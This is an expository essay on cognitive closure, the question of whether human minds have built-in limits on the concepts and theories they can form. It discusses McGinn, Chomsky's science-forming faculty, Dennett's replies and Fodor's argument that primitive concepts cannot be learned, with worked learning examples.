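# Whether human minds have inherent limits on the concepts and theories they can form

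## What it means for a mind to be closed to a concept or a theory

Cognitive closure is the inability of a kind of mind, because of its makeup, to form certain concepts or understand certain theories. Other animals have such limits. A dog, for example, will never understand prime numbers, however it is trained. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether humans have them too. The linguist Noam Chomsky and the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Colin McGinn hold that they do. Critics often call these thinkers the "new mysterians", a label from the philosopher Owen Flanagan. Some critics reply that people can learn concepts they lacked at birth, or that a brain able to run any computation has no such limits. Others point out that instruments, notation and collaboration let people understand much more than one brain could alone.

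A dog can see seven biscuits on the floor but cannot understand that seven is prime. Twelve biscuits can be arranged in a rectangle, such as three rows of four, while seven can only form a single line, which is what makes seven prime. More biscuits, more time or an explanation would not help the dog. Similarly, Chomsky (2014) writes in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that no amount of training will get a rat through a maze whose correct turns follow the prime numbers, because the rat lacks the concept.

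Human minds would be closed to a truth in the same way as the dog's if no person could think it, even with the evidence in plain view and a patient teacher, and the reason lay in the human mind. People might be more frustrated than the dog, since the biscuits do not puzzle the dog. McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), points out that a mind can recognise a problem and still be unable, even in principle, to formulate the solution.

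### Concepts, theories and hypothesis spaces

A concept allows a thinker to have thoughts about a particular thing or property. Without the concept of a prime number, for example, a person cannot wonder whether 91 is prime, or even mistakenly believe that it is (91 is 7 times 13). A theory is a set of connected claims that explains some range of facts. Because those claims are made up of concepts, a mind that lacks a concept cannot grasp any theory that requires it.

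A learner's hypothesis space is the set of all hypotheses it can consider. Evidence can only favour one member of this set over another. For example, if a learner can consider only straight lines and sees a hundred points that lie on a parabola, it will settle on the straight line that fits them best. Another thousand points would help it identify that line more precisely, but would not lead it to consider a parabola.

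Fodor (1983), in *Modularity of Mind*, treats the typical psychological process as a sequence of transformations of mental representations. The language of thought hypothesis, which Fodor also defended, adds that these representations are symbols that combine as words do in sentences. If so, a small stock of basic symbols yields endlessly many thoughts, but perhaps not every thought. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) uses the term "compositional closure" for the range of concepts a learner can compose from its stock. A concept outside that range is not in the learner's hypothesis space.

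*A Mathematical Theory of Understanding* (2026) gives a version of this idea that makes the structure easy to see. A mind $m$ begins with a set $A$ of concepts that it takes as given. It also has expansion rules, each of which makes a new concept accessible once the mind has mastered certain others. A child who knows addition can follow a lesson that explains multiplication as repeated addition, and a child who does not know addition cannot. Apply every rule whose prerequisites the mind has met, add the results, and repeat until nothing new appears. The outcome is a set $\mathrm{cl}_m(A)$ with three properties:

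- It contains everything the mind started with: $A \subseteq \mathrm{cl}_m(A)$.
- A richer start never leads to less: if $A \subseteq B$, then $\mathrm{cl}_m(A) \subseteq \mathrm{cl}_m(B)$.
- Running the process again adds nothing: $\mathrm{cl}_m(\mathrm{cl}_m(A)) = \mathrm{cl}_m(A)$.

Mathematicians call this set, which contains everything the mind can reach, the closure of $A$. McGinn instead uses "closure" to describe a mind's inability to reach something. In these terms, a mind is closed to a concept $c$ when $c$ lies outside $\mathrm{cl}_m(A)$. The last of the three properties implies that more time would not help a mind that has already reached everything its rules allow. Anyone who denies that people are in this position has to argue that experience can enlarge $A$, that the rules themselves can change, or that the human set already includes everything, and critics of closure have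 tried all three.

The child who lacks addition, incidentally, is not closed to multiplication. Somebody can teach the child addition first.

### McGinn's closure and Fodor's boundedness

On McGinn's definition, a type of mind is cognitively closed to a property (or a theory) exactly when none of its ways of forming concepts can give it a grasp of that property (or an understanding of that theory). Closure is therefore relative to a type of mind. A monkey may be able to grasp things that a rat cannot, and a human things that a monkey cannot. A property can be real even if some minds are closed to it. The invisible parts of the electromagnetic spectrum are as real as the visible parts, and electrons exist whether or not monkeys can think about them.

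McGinn illustrates closure with an imaginary mind that works as David Hume thought human minds work, with every idea copied from a sensory impression. Such a mind could never form the concept of an atom, because it has never perceived one. It therefore could not understand theories about atoms or explain the many visible events that atoms explain. It might notice that those events need explaining, but they would always mystify it, even though nothing about them is mysterious in itself. Human minds are different because people can form hypotheses about things they cannot perceive. But McGinn argues that human minds must also work on some set of principles, and that nothing guarantees those principles are enough to solve every problem people can recognize.

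Fodor calls a mind "epistemically bounded" if its own organisation places significant restrictions on the beliefs it can entertain. The word "significant" excludes trivial limits, such as our inability to entertain a belief that would take a thousand years to spell out, which alone hardly puts a part of nature out of reach. Fodor's claim is more general than McGinn's, which concerns particular problems, above all consciousness. Fodor thinks that the internal structure of any finite thinking system limits what it can represent, and that people must therefore have limits somewhere.

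Besides missing concepts, the philosopher André Kukla's *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) identifies syntactic, abductive and implementational limits on a mind. Roughly, a mind might have all the concepts a hypothesis needs but be unable to combine them (syntactic), never come up with the combination (abductive), or run out of memory while trying to hold it (implementational). *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* (2026) describes an implementational limit. Grasping a proposition uses attention and memory, so a finite mind may be able to grasp each of two propositions but not their conjunction. Kukla also distinguishes the limits of an individual from those of a society, which may differ.

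### Three conditions

Most of what people do not know has nothing to do with closure. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, find three conditions implicit in McGinn's position, which they take to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient for closure.

A mind is closed to a concept or theory only if the obstacle lies in the mind itself. Astronomers cannot observe anything beyond the edge of the visible universe, but neither could any other being in the same place, whatever its intellect. The same is true of predicting indeterministic events. If nothing settles in advance when a radioactive atom will decay, even a godlike mind could not predict the moment with certainty. In both cases people already have the concepts they need. They can describe a galaxy beyond the horizon or a decay at noon tomorrow, but they have no way to find out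 whether the description is true.

Another exclusion comes from logic, in an argument the logician Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Suppose that the number of bricks in some vanished Roman wall was even, and that nobody ever knows this. If $p$ is the fact about the bricks and $K$ means "someone knows that", then $p \land \neg Kp$ is true, but nobody can know it. To know it, someone would have to know $p$, which would make $\neg Kp$ false. *Taming Fitch's and Humberstone's Paradoxes* notes that one can still suppose or even believe such a statement. Only knowing it is impossible, and this holds for any reflective mind.

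McGinn distinguishes relative closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from absolute closure, where no possible mind could. Elementary arithmetic is only relatively closed to armadillos. He leaves open whether the problem of consciousness is absolutely closed, because every possible mind might have to form its concepts in ways that miss the answer. Even then, the obstacle would lie in how minds form concepts, so asking whether a different mind could do better does not quite work as a test of closure in his sense.

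Closure also requires that the mind be unable, even in principle, to form the concept or theory. Some questions will go unanswered forever only because nobody has the time, money or interest to answer them, and these are not cases of closure. Chomsky makes the same distinction between problems, which people can in principle solve, and mysteries, which they cannot.

The remaining condition is that access fails completely, so people who are closed to some property of the world can never produce a true theory or description of it. They can still produce untrue theories that feel satisfying, and McGinn thinks philosophers have produced several of these about the mind.

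These demanding conditions make closure hard to establish. Even a very old unsolved problem is weak evidence of closure by itself. McGinn grants that long failure to solve a problem is "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

### Having a theory and grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry (2017) distinguish two senses of "understanding". The first is a relation between a theory and the world, in which people have representational access to some part of the world if they can produce a true theory of it. The second is a relation between a theory and a mind, in which a person has the sense of grasping the theory intuitively. Representational closure is the inability, in principle, to produce the true theory. Vlerick and Boudry called the inability to grasp it intuitively "psychological closure". *The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) renamed this "imaginative closure" because "psychological"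 seemed too broad.

Their clearest example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Shifting a copy of a square in a new direction and joining each corner to its copy produces a cube, with 4 + 4 + 4 = 12 edges. Doing the same with a cube, which has 12 edges and 8 corners, produces a tesseract, with 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges. Anyone can check this sum, but hardly anyone, and perhaps no one, can picture a tesseract the way everybody can picture a cube. Mathematicians therefore have representational access to the tesseract but may well lack imaginative access.

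The two kinds of access can combine in four ways.

| | People can grasp a theory intuitively | People cannot grasp the true theory intuitively |
|---|---|---|
| People can produce the true theory | Full understanding, as with the Earth's motion around the Sun | Imaginative closure alone; quantum superposition is a candidate |
| People cannot produce the true theory | They grasp a false theory in its place; Ptolemy's astronomy is a partial example | Both kinds of closure, as with a dog and electrons |

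Ptolemy's Earth-centred system was wrong but made intuitive sense to people. Astronomers eventually found a better theory, so they were never closed to the truth in principle. Quantum superposition, in which a particle can be in two places at once, is only a possible example of imaginative closure. Physicists use the equations with great accuracy but find them very hard to make sense of, yet Boudry and colleagues report that experts do acquire some feel for the subject. Boudry and colleagues don't define imaginative closure exactly, so it is unclear how much of this feel someone would need to count as grasping the idea.

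The table also leaves out a possible kind of theory, one that people would never discover but could follow without much difficulty if someone explained it. Failing to discover an idea is different from failing to understand it, since no physicist in 1700 had thought of curved spacetime, yet students now learn about it from textbooks. Vlerick and Boudry define representational closure as the inability to produce a theory, so a theory of this kind belongs in their bottom row, but neither cell there describes a true theory that people could grasp. Under McGinn's definition, by contrast, a concept that people can learn from a teacher is not closed to them.

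Boudry and colleagues add two distinctions. The first is between hard and soft limits. A hard limit, which they compare to a wall, is a point past which no progress is possible. A soft limit is more like a swamp, where further progress gets steadily harder. Only a hard limit amounts to closure, although a severe enough soft limit could also leave a truth undiscovered for good. The second distinction is between an unaided brain and a scaffolded one, which works with notation, instruments, computers and other people. No human eye can see ultraviolet light, but physicists have detected it for two centuries. A claim about human limits can easily be true of the unaided brain and false of the scaffolded one.

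### Earlier versions of the idea

People suspected that human faculties might not match the world long before this vocabulary existed. In the seventeenth century John Locke held that people's ideas of matter depend so closely on perception that a true science of matter lies beyond them. Hume wrote that Isaac Newton, by showing the imperfections of the mechanical picture of nature, had returned nature's ultimate secrets to permanent obscurity. Immanuel Kant argued that the human mind imposes its own categories, such as causality, on whatever it thinks about, so people cannot know things as they are in themselves. In 1872 the physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond, in *Ignoramos et ignorabimus*, argued that natural science could explain neither the nature of matter and force nor the origin of consciousness. He imagined a mind that could calculate the position and motion of every atom in a brain,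 and argued that it would find only matter in motion and nothing to explain a feeling of pain. His closing word, "Ignorabimus" ("we will not know"), annoyed the mathematician David Hilbert, who declared in 1900 that mathematics has no ignorabimus. Since du Bois-Reymond's limit would stop even a perfect calculator, it is not specific to the human species. Locke's limit is closer to the modern idea. McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong about matter, but Chomsky thinks he was right. In Chomsky's account, scientists after Newton stopped expecting the world itself to be intelligible and settled for intelligible theories about it.

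## Chomsky's argument that the capacity for science has built-in limits

Chomsky's argument for limits on science starts with how children learn to talk. A child hears a modest sample of sentences and learns a grammar that covers endless new ones. Chomsky thinks this is possible only because children are born with a mental structure that excludes most of the grammars the sample would allow. Scientists also arrive at rich theories from evidence that would fit many others. He infers that they too rely on an inborn structure, which puts some theories within human reach and others outside it. He made this argument in *Reflections on Language* (1975) and was still making it, in much the same steps, forty years later.

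### From grammar to science

In *Minimal Computation and the Architecture of Language* (2016), Chomsky discusses the sentence "Instinctively, birds that fly swim". English speakers take "instinctively" to modify "swim", although "fly" is the nearer word. Attaching the adverb to the nearest verb would be a very simple rule, but speakers go by the structure of the sentence instead. Because "fly" sits inside the phrase "birds that fly", the main verb "swim" is structurally closer to the adverb, even though more words separate them.

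Chomsky holds that all languages work this way, and that children know it without hearing anything that could have taught them. He explains this by proposing that children never consider rules based on word order. He calls the theory of the genetic endowment behind this "universal grammar." The endowment helps children learn language but also restricts them. Researchers have tested people on invented languages whose rules count words. Such a language could be perfectly regular, but on Chomsky's view children would not acquire it the way they acquire English.

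Not everyone accepts this first step. In *The learnability of abstract syntactic principles*, Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier (2011) built an idealised learner that could consider grammars with and without nested phrases. Given ordinary speech addressed to one child, it favoured grammars with nested phrases. If children learn this way, they are able to consider grammars without nested phrases but reject them on the evidence.

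Even if Chomsky is right about grammar, physics need not have similar limits. In an interview on chomsky.info, he describes the language faculty as one of several cognitive systems in the mind with quite distinct properties. He uses the term "science-forming faculty" for the innate capacities that do for theories what universal grammar does for languages.

His main support for such a faculty comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914), who used the word "abduction" for coming up with a hypothesis that would explain a puzzling fact. In lectures he gave in 1903, Peirce pointed out that a physicist could think of trillions of hypotheses about a phenomenon, yet usually gets close to the right one within a dozen guesses. Twelve random guesses among a trillion hypotheses would have about a 1 in 83 billion chance of including the right one. Peirce concluded that people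 have an instinct for guessing, and he compared it with the instinct that leads a newly hatched chick to peck at food without first working through every possible theory of what to do.

In *What Kind of Creatures Are We?* (2016), Chomsky borrows Peirce's phrase "admissible hypotheses" for the limited set of hypotheses that the mind supplies and inquiry then tests. Philosophers often describe Peirce's notion of abduction as inference to the best explanation. That describes how we choose from the set without explaining why the set is limited, and Chomsky objects that it leaves out Peirce's most important claim, which is that the limit exists before we start choosing.

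Chomsky then concludes, "as a matter of simple logic", that a system that supplies some hypotheses must exclude others, or at least leave them too remote for people ever to reach. He expects the same of questions, so a different kind of mind might ask some that would never occur to a human. He compares this to physical growth. The genes that let a human embryo grow arms and legs also prevent it from growing wings, and an embryo without such constraints would become a shapeless creature moulded by accidents of its surroundings. He thinks this is so obvious that "mysterianism" should be called "truism".

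### A learner with no preferences

A small example shows precisely how scope and limits are linked. Suppose that objects vary in colour (red or green), shape (round or square) and size (large or small), giving 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. Each kind either falls under a given concept or does not, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible concepts. A teacher picks one of these concepts, shows the learner objects one at a time, and says whether each falls under it. The learner must predict the answer for objects it has not yet seen.

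One learner can form only conjunctions, such as "red and round" or "small". For each of the three features, a conjunction requires one value, requires the other, or ignores the feature. That gives $3^3 = 27$ conjunctions, including the one that ignores every feature and so covers everything. Another learner can form all 256 concepts and has no preference among them. The table shows how many concepts each learner has left as the teacher goes through a lesson on "red and round".

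| Latest object and the teacher's answer | Conjunctions that still fit | Concepts of any kind that still fit |
|---|---|---|
| (before the lesson) | 27 | 256 |
| Large red round: yes | 8 | 128 |
| Small red round: yes | 4 | 64 |
| Small red square: no | 2 | 32 |
| Large green round: no | 1 | 16 |

After four objects, the conjunction learner has found the concept and can predict the other four correctly. The unbiased learner can remember the answers it has seen, but it still has 16 possible concepts left. For any object it has not seen, 8 of the 16 include it and 8 leave it out, so the learner has no basis for a prediction. After three more objects, it still has two concepts left, and they disagree about the eighth object, so it cannot predict that one either.

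The computer scientist Tom Mitchell made this point in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980). Inductive bias is whatever leads a learner to favour some hypotheses over others that fit the data equally well. A learner without any bias cannot go beyond its data. This is true of all learners, including humans, so Chomsky is right to this extent.

The conjunction learner is fast, but there are concepts it cannot learn. Suppose the teacher's concept is "red or round, but not both". The learner sees a large red square (yes) and a large green round object (yes), and the only concepts that still fit are "large" and "everything". Then it sees a large red round object (no), which rules out both. The learner could notice that it had failed, but none of its 27 concepts is correct, and more examples would not help. If the lesson had stopped after two objects, the learner would have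 settled on a wrong answer without noticing.

But a learner can be biased without excluding any concept. A learner that can form all 256 concepts might try the conjunctions first, then pairs of conjunctions joined by "or", then longer combinations. In the lesson on "red and round", it would settle on the right answer after four objects, as quickly as the conjunction learner. In the other lesson, it would rule out every conjunction after three objects, move on to pairs, and arrive at "red and square, or green and round" after some more examples. This learner generalises well and can learn every concept, though the ones far down its list take more evidence.

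The example therefore shows that a learner must at least rank hypotheses, but not that it must exclude any. Chomsky allows for both ranking and exclusion when he speaks of hypotheses that are inaccessible "altogether" or too remote. His comparison with arms and wings suggests outright exclusion, since no amount of experience makes a person grow wings. Critics dispute that minds are like limbs in this respect.

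A ranking can still be a severe obstacle, because people might never consider a true theory that is low on their list. With twenty features instead of three, the number of possible concepts has more than 315,000 digits, and any learner can rank only a tiny share of them near the top.

Some human biases do look like rankings. In *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, Michael Vlerick (2017) cites the philosophers Helen De Cruz and Johan De Smedt, who argue that people's intuitive line between humans and other animals misled students of human evolution. In 1950 the biologist Ernst Mayr placed all human ancestors in a single line of descent, although evolution usually branches. Fossils of several other human-like species have since counted against this view. Vlerick grants that Mayr may have had other reasons, but if the bias influenced him, it delayed the better theory without preventing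 it.

### From excluded theories to unreachable truths

A learner with a hard limit misses a truth only if it cannot represent that truth. In *Reflections on Language*, Chomsky asked how the theories that people can form relate to the theories that are true, and suggested that the overlap might be small. In the example, the conjunction learner could find the teacher's concept about one time in ten if the teacher chose at random from all 256. It would never fail if the teacher chose only conjunctions, and it would then have no reason to suspect a limit.

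So the argument also needs the premise that some truths about nature lie outside the range of theories humans can form. The history of science provides only limited evidence about this premise. People have found many successful theories, so the overlap between the theories humans can form and the true ones is not tiny. But the record contains only theories that people were able to find, and nobody can count the ones they missed.

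Vlerick objects that Chomsky and others confuse how people represent the world with the things they represent. Biology prevents humans from slithering like snakes, but they can still walk to where snakes go. Similarly, an innate limit on forms of thought need not put any part of the world out of reach. Chomsky himself gives an example when he notes that people, who cannot navigate as bees and ants do, can sometimes match these feats with instruments.

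This reply works when the same thing can be represented in more than one way. The conjunction learner has no alternative, because none of its concepts picks out the objects that are red or round but not both. The dog from the previous section does not seem to have another way of representing prime numbers either. Vlerick claims only that there is no reason in principle why human representations could not cover everything, and he accepts that people may be unable to represent the world in some ways. He imagines humans without an innate sense of number. They would probably never have developed mathematics, and most of modern science would have been beyond them. Alien scientists with mental abilities that people lack might see humans as similarly limited.

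### Two opposite lessons from evolution

The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *How the Mind Works* (1997), bases a similar conclusion on natural selection. Human minds evolved to solve problems that affected our ancestors' survival and reproduction, such as finding food and dealing with rivals. Understanding consciousness or free will gave them no such advantage. Pinker suggests that philosophers have made so little progress on these subjects because the human mind is not equipped to understand them. Darwin raised a more general doubt in a letter that Vlerick quotes, asking whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind.

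Other philosophers draw a much more hopeful lesson. Paul Griffiths and John Wilkins, in *Crossing the Milvian Bridge* (2015), argue that selection tends to favour true beliefs about everyday matters, because an animal that is wrong about predators and food tends to act badly. Selection did not test beliefs about atoms in this way, but people reached them using ordinary abilities that it did test. Nicholas Rescher, in *A Useful Inheritance* (1990), argues that intelligence could only have evolved in a world with regularities that intelligent creatures could exploit, so we should expect some fit between the mind and nature. Rescher's optimism is limited, though, as he regards human science as the product of one particular sort of creature, and Vlerick takes the idea of alien scientists partly from him.

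Neither inference supports much of a conclusion about problems our ancestors did not face. People discovered quantum mechanics even though hunting and gathering did not require it, so the fact that selection never favoured an ability is weak evidence that people lack it. But a mind that forms reliable beliefs about leopards might still be unable to understand consciousness.

Chomsky's argument does not depend on natural selection having shaped the mind for particular tasks. Peirce thought selection explained the instinct for guessing, but Chomsky disagreed in *Language and Problems of Knowledge* (1988). He allowed that chimpanzees might fear snakes because those without the fear died young, but he found it absurd to explain the ability to discover quantum theory that way. Daniel Dennett opens "Chomsky Contra Darwin", a section of *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), with another of Chomsky's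 remarks from 1988, that it is hard even to imagine how selection could have produced language or wings. Chomsky thought that where science succeeds, the human mind happens to match some part of the world. If the match is luck, there is no reason to expect it to extend to everything, and we cannot tell from biology alone where it stops.

### Problems and mysteries

When Chomsky first distinguished problems from mysteries in the 1970s, he did so more loosely than in his later work. He called issues problems if they seemed within reach of methods people understood moderately well, and mysteries if they remained as obscure as when they were first raised. He admitted that the sorting partly reflected his own judgement. In his later work, a mystery is something beyond the cognitive capacity of a particular organism, so the same question can be a mystery for people and easy for another kind of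 mind.

His usual example is the everyday use of language. What people say is normally appropriate to their situation, but the situation does not cause them to say it. Chomsky thinks linguists have learned a great deal about the grammar that speakers draw on and almost nothing about how speakers decide what to say. He cites the neuroscientists Emilio Bizzi and Robert Ajemian, who wrote in 2015 that researchers studying voluntary movement had some idea of how the puppet and its strings work but lacked insight into the puppeteer. Chomsky suspects that people can conceive of events only as determined or random, and that free action may be neither.

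Obscurity of this sort has several possible explanations. People's concepts may be too limited, or they may have asked the question badly, and *Mind, language, and the limits of inquiry* (2005) mentions that Chomsky recognises both possibilities. The problem may also lie in a neighbouring science. Bertrand Russell observed in 1927 that nobody could reduce the laws of chemistry to those of physics. In Chomsky's account, the reduction was impossible with the physics of the time, and quantum theory then changed physics enough for the two to fit together. A chemist who had declared the matter a permanent mystery would have been wrong within a few years. Chomsky thinks neuroscience may need a similar upheaval before it can account for the mind, which is a reason to hesitate before calling the mind's workings a mystery.

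Chomsky also counts some questions as mysteries because the evidence is lost. The biologist Richard Lewontin argued that we will never learn how human cognition evolved, and Chomsky agrees. This would not be cognitive closure in McGinn's sense, since people can understand the question and the possible answers. Chomsky treats such cases as a narrower kind of mystery, but he uses the same word for both kinds, which makes the difference easy to miss.

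### What Newton's contemporaries found absurd

Chomsky's favourite historical evidence is the reception of Newton's theory of gravity. Scientists of the seventeenth century held the mechanical philosophy, the view that the world is a machine whose parts move one another by direct contact, as in a clock. Galileo considered a theory intelligible only if people could build a device that duplicated what it described. In Newton's theory, however, the Sun attracts the Earth across empty space. The theory specifies how the strength of the attraction depends on the two masses and the distance between them, but it describes nothing that could transmit it. Newton called action at a distance "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it, and he looked for a way to avoid it for the rest of his life.

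Later physicists stopped looking for the machinery and used the law without it. Chomsky thinks this retreat, from seeking an intelligible world to seeking intelligible theories, matters more than people generally recognise, though he adds that historians of science have understood it. The nineteenth-century historian Friedrich Lange, whom Chomsky quotes, thought people had merely grown so used to the idea of a force acting through empty space that they no longer noticed the difficulty.

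Chomsky suggests that the mechanical philosophy was close to common sense, and some experimental evidence supports this. Vlerick describes studies in which the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Renée Baillargeon tested infants between three and eight months old. Infants look longer at events that seem impossible to them, and the results suggest that they expect objects to move one another only by contact. They are too young to have learned this from lessons or from much handling of objects.

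The expectation troubled Newton, but it did not stop him from producing a theory that violated it and predicted the motions of the planets extremely well. If the expectation is innate, this is good evidence that human nature restricts which theories people find satisfying, but it is evidence against the claim that human nature restricts which theories they can produce. In Vlerick and Boudry's terms, Newton's contemporaries had representational access to gravity but lacked imaginative access.

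Einstein's general theory of relativity (1915) later removed the instant action at a distance that had seemed absurd in Newton's theory. In Einstein's theory, masses curve the space and time around them, and changes in gravity spread at the speed of light. Galileo might not have been much happier with this account, since no artisan can build a mechanical model of curved spacetime.

Pierre Jacob, in his review of *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, notices a tension in Chomsky's argument. On Chomsky's account, scientists after Newton made progress by giving up the hope that the world would make sense to them. Scientists who work this way should ignore whatever baffles common sense, so the fact that gravity or free will baffles common sense is a poor guide to where science must stop. Chomsky comes close to conceding this when he says that an intelligible theory of free action might be possible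 even if free action is inconceivable to us.

### Whether science comes from a faculty

Jacob also doubts that science resembles language closely enough for the comparison to work. Children acquire their first language without explicit teaching, but students learn scientific theories from teachers. Scientists also cooperate, publish and argue, while Chomsky sees language as a property of the individual mind. One could add that nearly every child learns to speak within a few years, whereas modern physics took thousands of years to appear and most people never learn much of it.

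Chomsky could reply that teaching only works on a mind that is ready for it, since a cat would learn nothing from a lecture on relativity. Students also have to go beyond the few examples their teachers give them, as children do with sentences. But the reason for thinking that children have a specialised grammar faculty was that nearly all of them learn grammar quickly and without help. This part of the evidence is missing for science, which has developed slowly and unevenly. Scientists also deliberately collect far more evidence whenever they cannot decide between theories.

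John Collins (2002) makes the most direct attack in *On the very idea of a science forming faculty*. He accepts that people can coherently call a particular question a problem or a mystery, but denies that a science-forming faculty is the best explanation of the supposed evidence for a general boundary between the two, even a fairly loose one. Drawing on cognitive science, he also concludes that it is "at best moot" whether science is the kind of thing that could be a faculty's competence. In Chomsky's linguistics, a competence is the body of knowledge that underlies an ability, such as a speaker's knowledge of grammar.

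If Collins is right, human science could still have limits. The learner in the example needed a bias whether or not it came from a specialised faculty, and people who do science with a mixture of perception, language, memory and mathematics are also finite learners. But Chomsky would lose his reason for expecting a definite, biologically fixed boundary that psychologists might one day map, as linguists try to map the possible human languages. If science depends on a collection of abilities that people can combine in new ways and supplement from outside, its limits might change.

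### Dennett's imaginary book

Dennett rejects the comparison between humans and other animals. A monkey cannot understand the answers to questions about electrons, but it cannot understand the questions either. People do understand questions about free will and consciousness, at least well enough to have argued about them for centuries. In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, Dennett attributes this difference to language and uses Chomsky's own linguistics to argue against him. English has infinitely many grammatical sentences, and a speaker can in principle understand any of them. A library of every possible book of up to 500 pages would therefore include the best account of free will that anyone could give in short English sentences. Dennett cannot believe that a normal reader would find that book incomprehensible.

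Chomsky's reply comes from the 2014 lecture, where he answers the physicist David Deutsch, who thinks that potential progress in knowledge is unbounded. Chomsky points out that "infinite" does not mean "limitless". English has infinitely many sentences, but none of them is Greek, and the infinitely many whole numbers do not include one half. Even the best English book on free will might be a bad book if the true theory needs a concept that no combination of English words expresses. Dennett could answer that English has taken in new words, such as "electron", as scientists needed them. They would then disagree about whether people can acquire really new concepts along with the new words.

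Dennett also moves rather quickly from reading sentences to understanding them. Many people can read a page of grammatical sentences on advanced mathematics and still have no idea what it is about. Some could learn with enough time and help, which favours Dennett, but it is not obvious that people could come to understand everything they can read.

A book in the imaginary library might be readable and still never be written. If each book has a million spaces and each space can hold any of 100 characters, there are $100^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible books, too many for anyone to find the right one by searching. Someone would have to think of the theory and write it down. Chomsky's claim about admissible hypotheses mainly concerns what people can think of. A theory that anyone could follow but no human would ever propose could therefore still be a mystery in his sense, though not a case of closure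 in McGinn's.

Dennett's argument works best for questions that people can already ask, but Chomsky thinks there may be others that human minds cannot even formulate. McGinn points out that people may also be unable to formulate the answer to a question they can ask. In 1700, for example, anyone could ask why the Sun shines, but nobody had the concept of nuclear fusion, which physicists had acquired by the 1930s.

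## Fodor's argument that new concepts cannot be learned

Fodor argued for more than thirty years that nobody ever learns a new concept. Nuclear fusion seems an obvious counterexample, since physicists could think about it in the 1930s but not in 1700. Fodor accepted that people learn which things their concepts apply to, but he denied that learning could give them a concept they could not already use in thought. If he is right, and if there is no other way to get new concepts, then people can never think anything that their minds could not express at birth.

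*The end of radical concept nativism* distinguishes three versions of Fodor's argument, from 1975, 1981 and 2008. The 1975 version is the most relevant to whether human minds have inherent limits.

### Learning as testing hypotheses

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor asked what learning a concept could consist of. He thought that in real learning, experience has to support what the learner ends up thinking. If a blow to the head left somebody able to think about Saturn, we would not say the person had learned the concept, because the blow was not evidence about anything. The only process Fodor knew of in which experience gives such support is forming and testing hypotheses.

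Psychologists had studied concept learning in just this way, with lessons much like the one on "red and round" in the previous section. They might show people some objects and tell them which ones were, say, "daxes". Suppose that a dax is anything small or red. Imagine a participant who considers four hypotheses, finds the two simplest ones more likely at first, and allows a 10% chance that any label is a mistake. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of a hypothesis $h$ after an observation $d$ is proportional to its old probability times the probability of the observation if $h$ is true:

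$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h)$$

The first object is small and blue, and the experimenter says it is a dax. "Small" scores 0.35 × 0.9 = 0.315, and "red" scores 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.035. Dividing each score by 0.5, the total for all four hypotheses, gives 63% and 7%. The table continues the calculation, with rounded percentages.

| Latest object and label | Small | Red | Small and red | Small or red |
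|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before the experiment) | 35 | 35 | 15 | 15 |
| Small blue: dax | 63 | 7 | 3 | 27 |
| Large red: dax | 17 | 17 | 1 | 65 |
| Small blue: dax | 20 | 2 | 0 | 78 |
| Large red: dax | 3 | 3 | 0 | 95 |

The participant ends up about 95% sure of the right answer, "small or red", which was on the list from the start. As with the learner who could consider only straight lines, the evidence favoured some hypotheses over others without adding any. Leaving "round" off the list amounts to giving it a probability of zero, which no evidence can raise because zero times anything is zero. To put it on the list, the participant would first need the concept ROUND. (Philosophers write the names of concepts in capitals.) Fodor therefore called this process "belief fixation" and denied that it was concept learning, although most people would say that the participant has learned the concept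 of a dax.

*The end of radical concept nativism* notes that the same point applies to statistical models that do not look like lists of hypotheses. Training a neural network changes the strengths of its connections, but the network's design fixes in advance which combinations of strengths are possible.

A participant who had never thought of SMALL OR RED could still put it together from SMALL, OR and RED. This would not increase what the participant's mind can express, just as writing a new program in Python does not increase what Python can express. A new primitive concept would, because a primitive concept is not a combination of others. But to learn a primitive concept C by testing hypotheses, the learner would have to consider something like "daxes are the things that are C", which requires already having C. If the learner could express the same hypothesis using other concepts, C would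 not be primitive. Fodor concluded that learning never increases a mind's expressive power.

Fodor did not think this was very original. In *Solutions to Fodor's Puzzle of Concept Acquisition* (Niyogi and Snedeker, 2005), the transcript of a symposium about his argument, he says that Hume and most other empiricists found it obvious that nobody learns primitive concepts. This did not trouble them because they thought the primitives were few and mostly sensory.

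Fodor also presented the argument in October 1975 at Royaumont Abbey near Paris, where Chomsky debated the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget. Piaget held that children build a series of increasingly powerful systems of logic through their own activity. Fodor asked how they could get from one system to the next. A child whose logic had only "and", "or" and "not" could think that Rex barks and Fido barks. But to learn what "all dogs bark" means, the child would need a hypothesis about when it is true, which "and", "or" and "not" cannot express. Even a list of every dog would not help, because the child would also have to think that these are *all* the dogs. The child's brain might mature and provide the stronger logic, but that would not be learning. Piaget objected that a newborn baby would then already have virtually everything that mathematicians such as Georg Cantor and David Hilbert later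 worked out. At the 2005 symposium, Fodor advised people to learn to live with conclusions of this kind.

### How many concepts are primitive

In 1981 Fodor argued that people do not build most of their concepts from a few dozen primitives, which would have made his conclusion fairly mild. His reason was that hardly any everyday concept has a definition. "Paint", for example, does not just mean "cover with paint", because a paint factory that explodes and covers the bystanders with paint has not painted them. Adding that a person must do the covering on purpose does not fix the definition. When Michelangelo dipped his brush, he covered its tip with paint on purpose, but he was not painting the brush. Fodor thought that attempts to define other concepts fail in similar ways, except for concepts that people deliberately introduced by definition, such as PRIME NUMBER.

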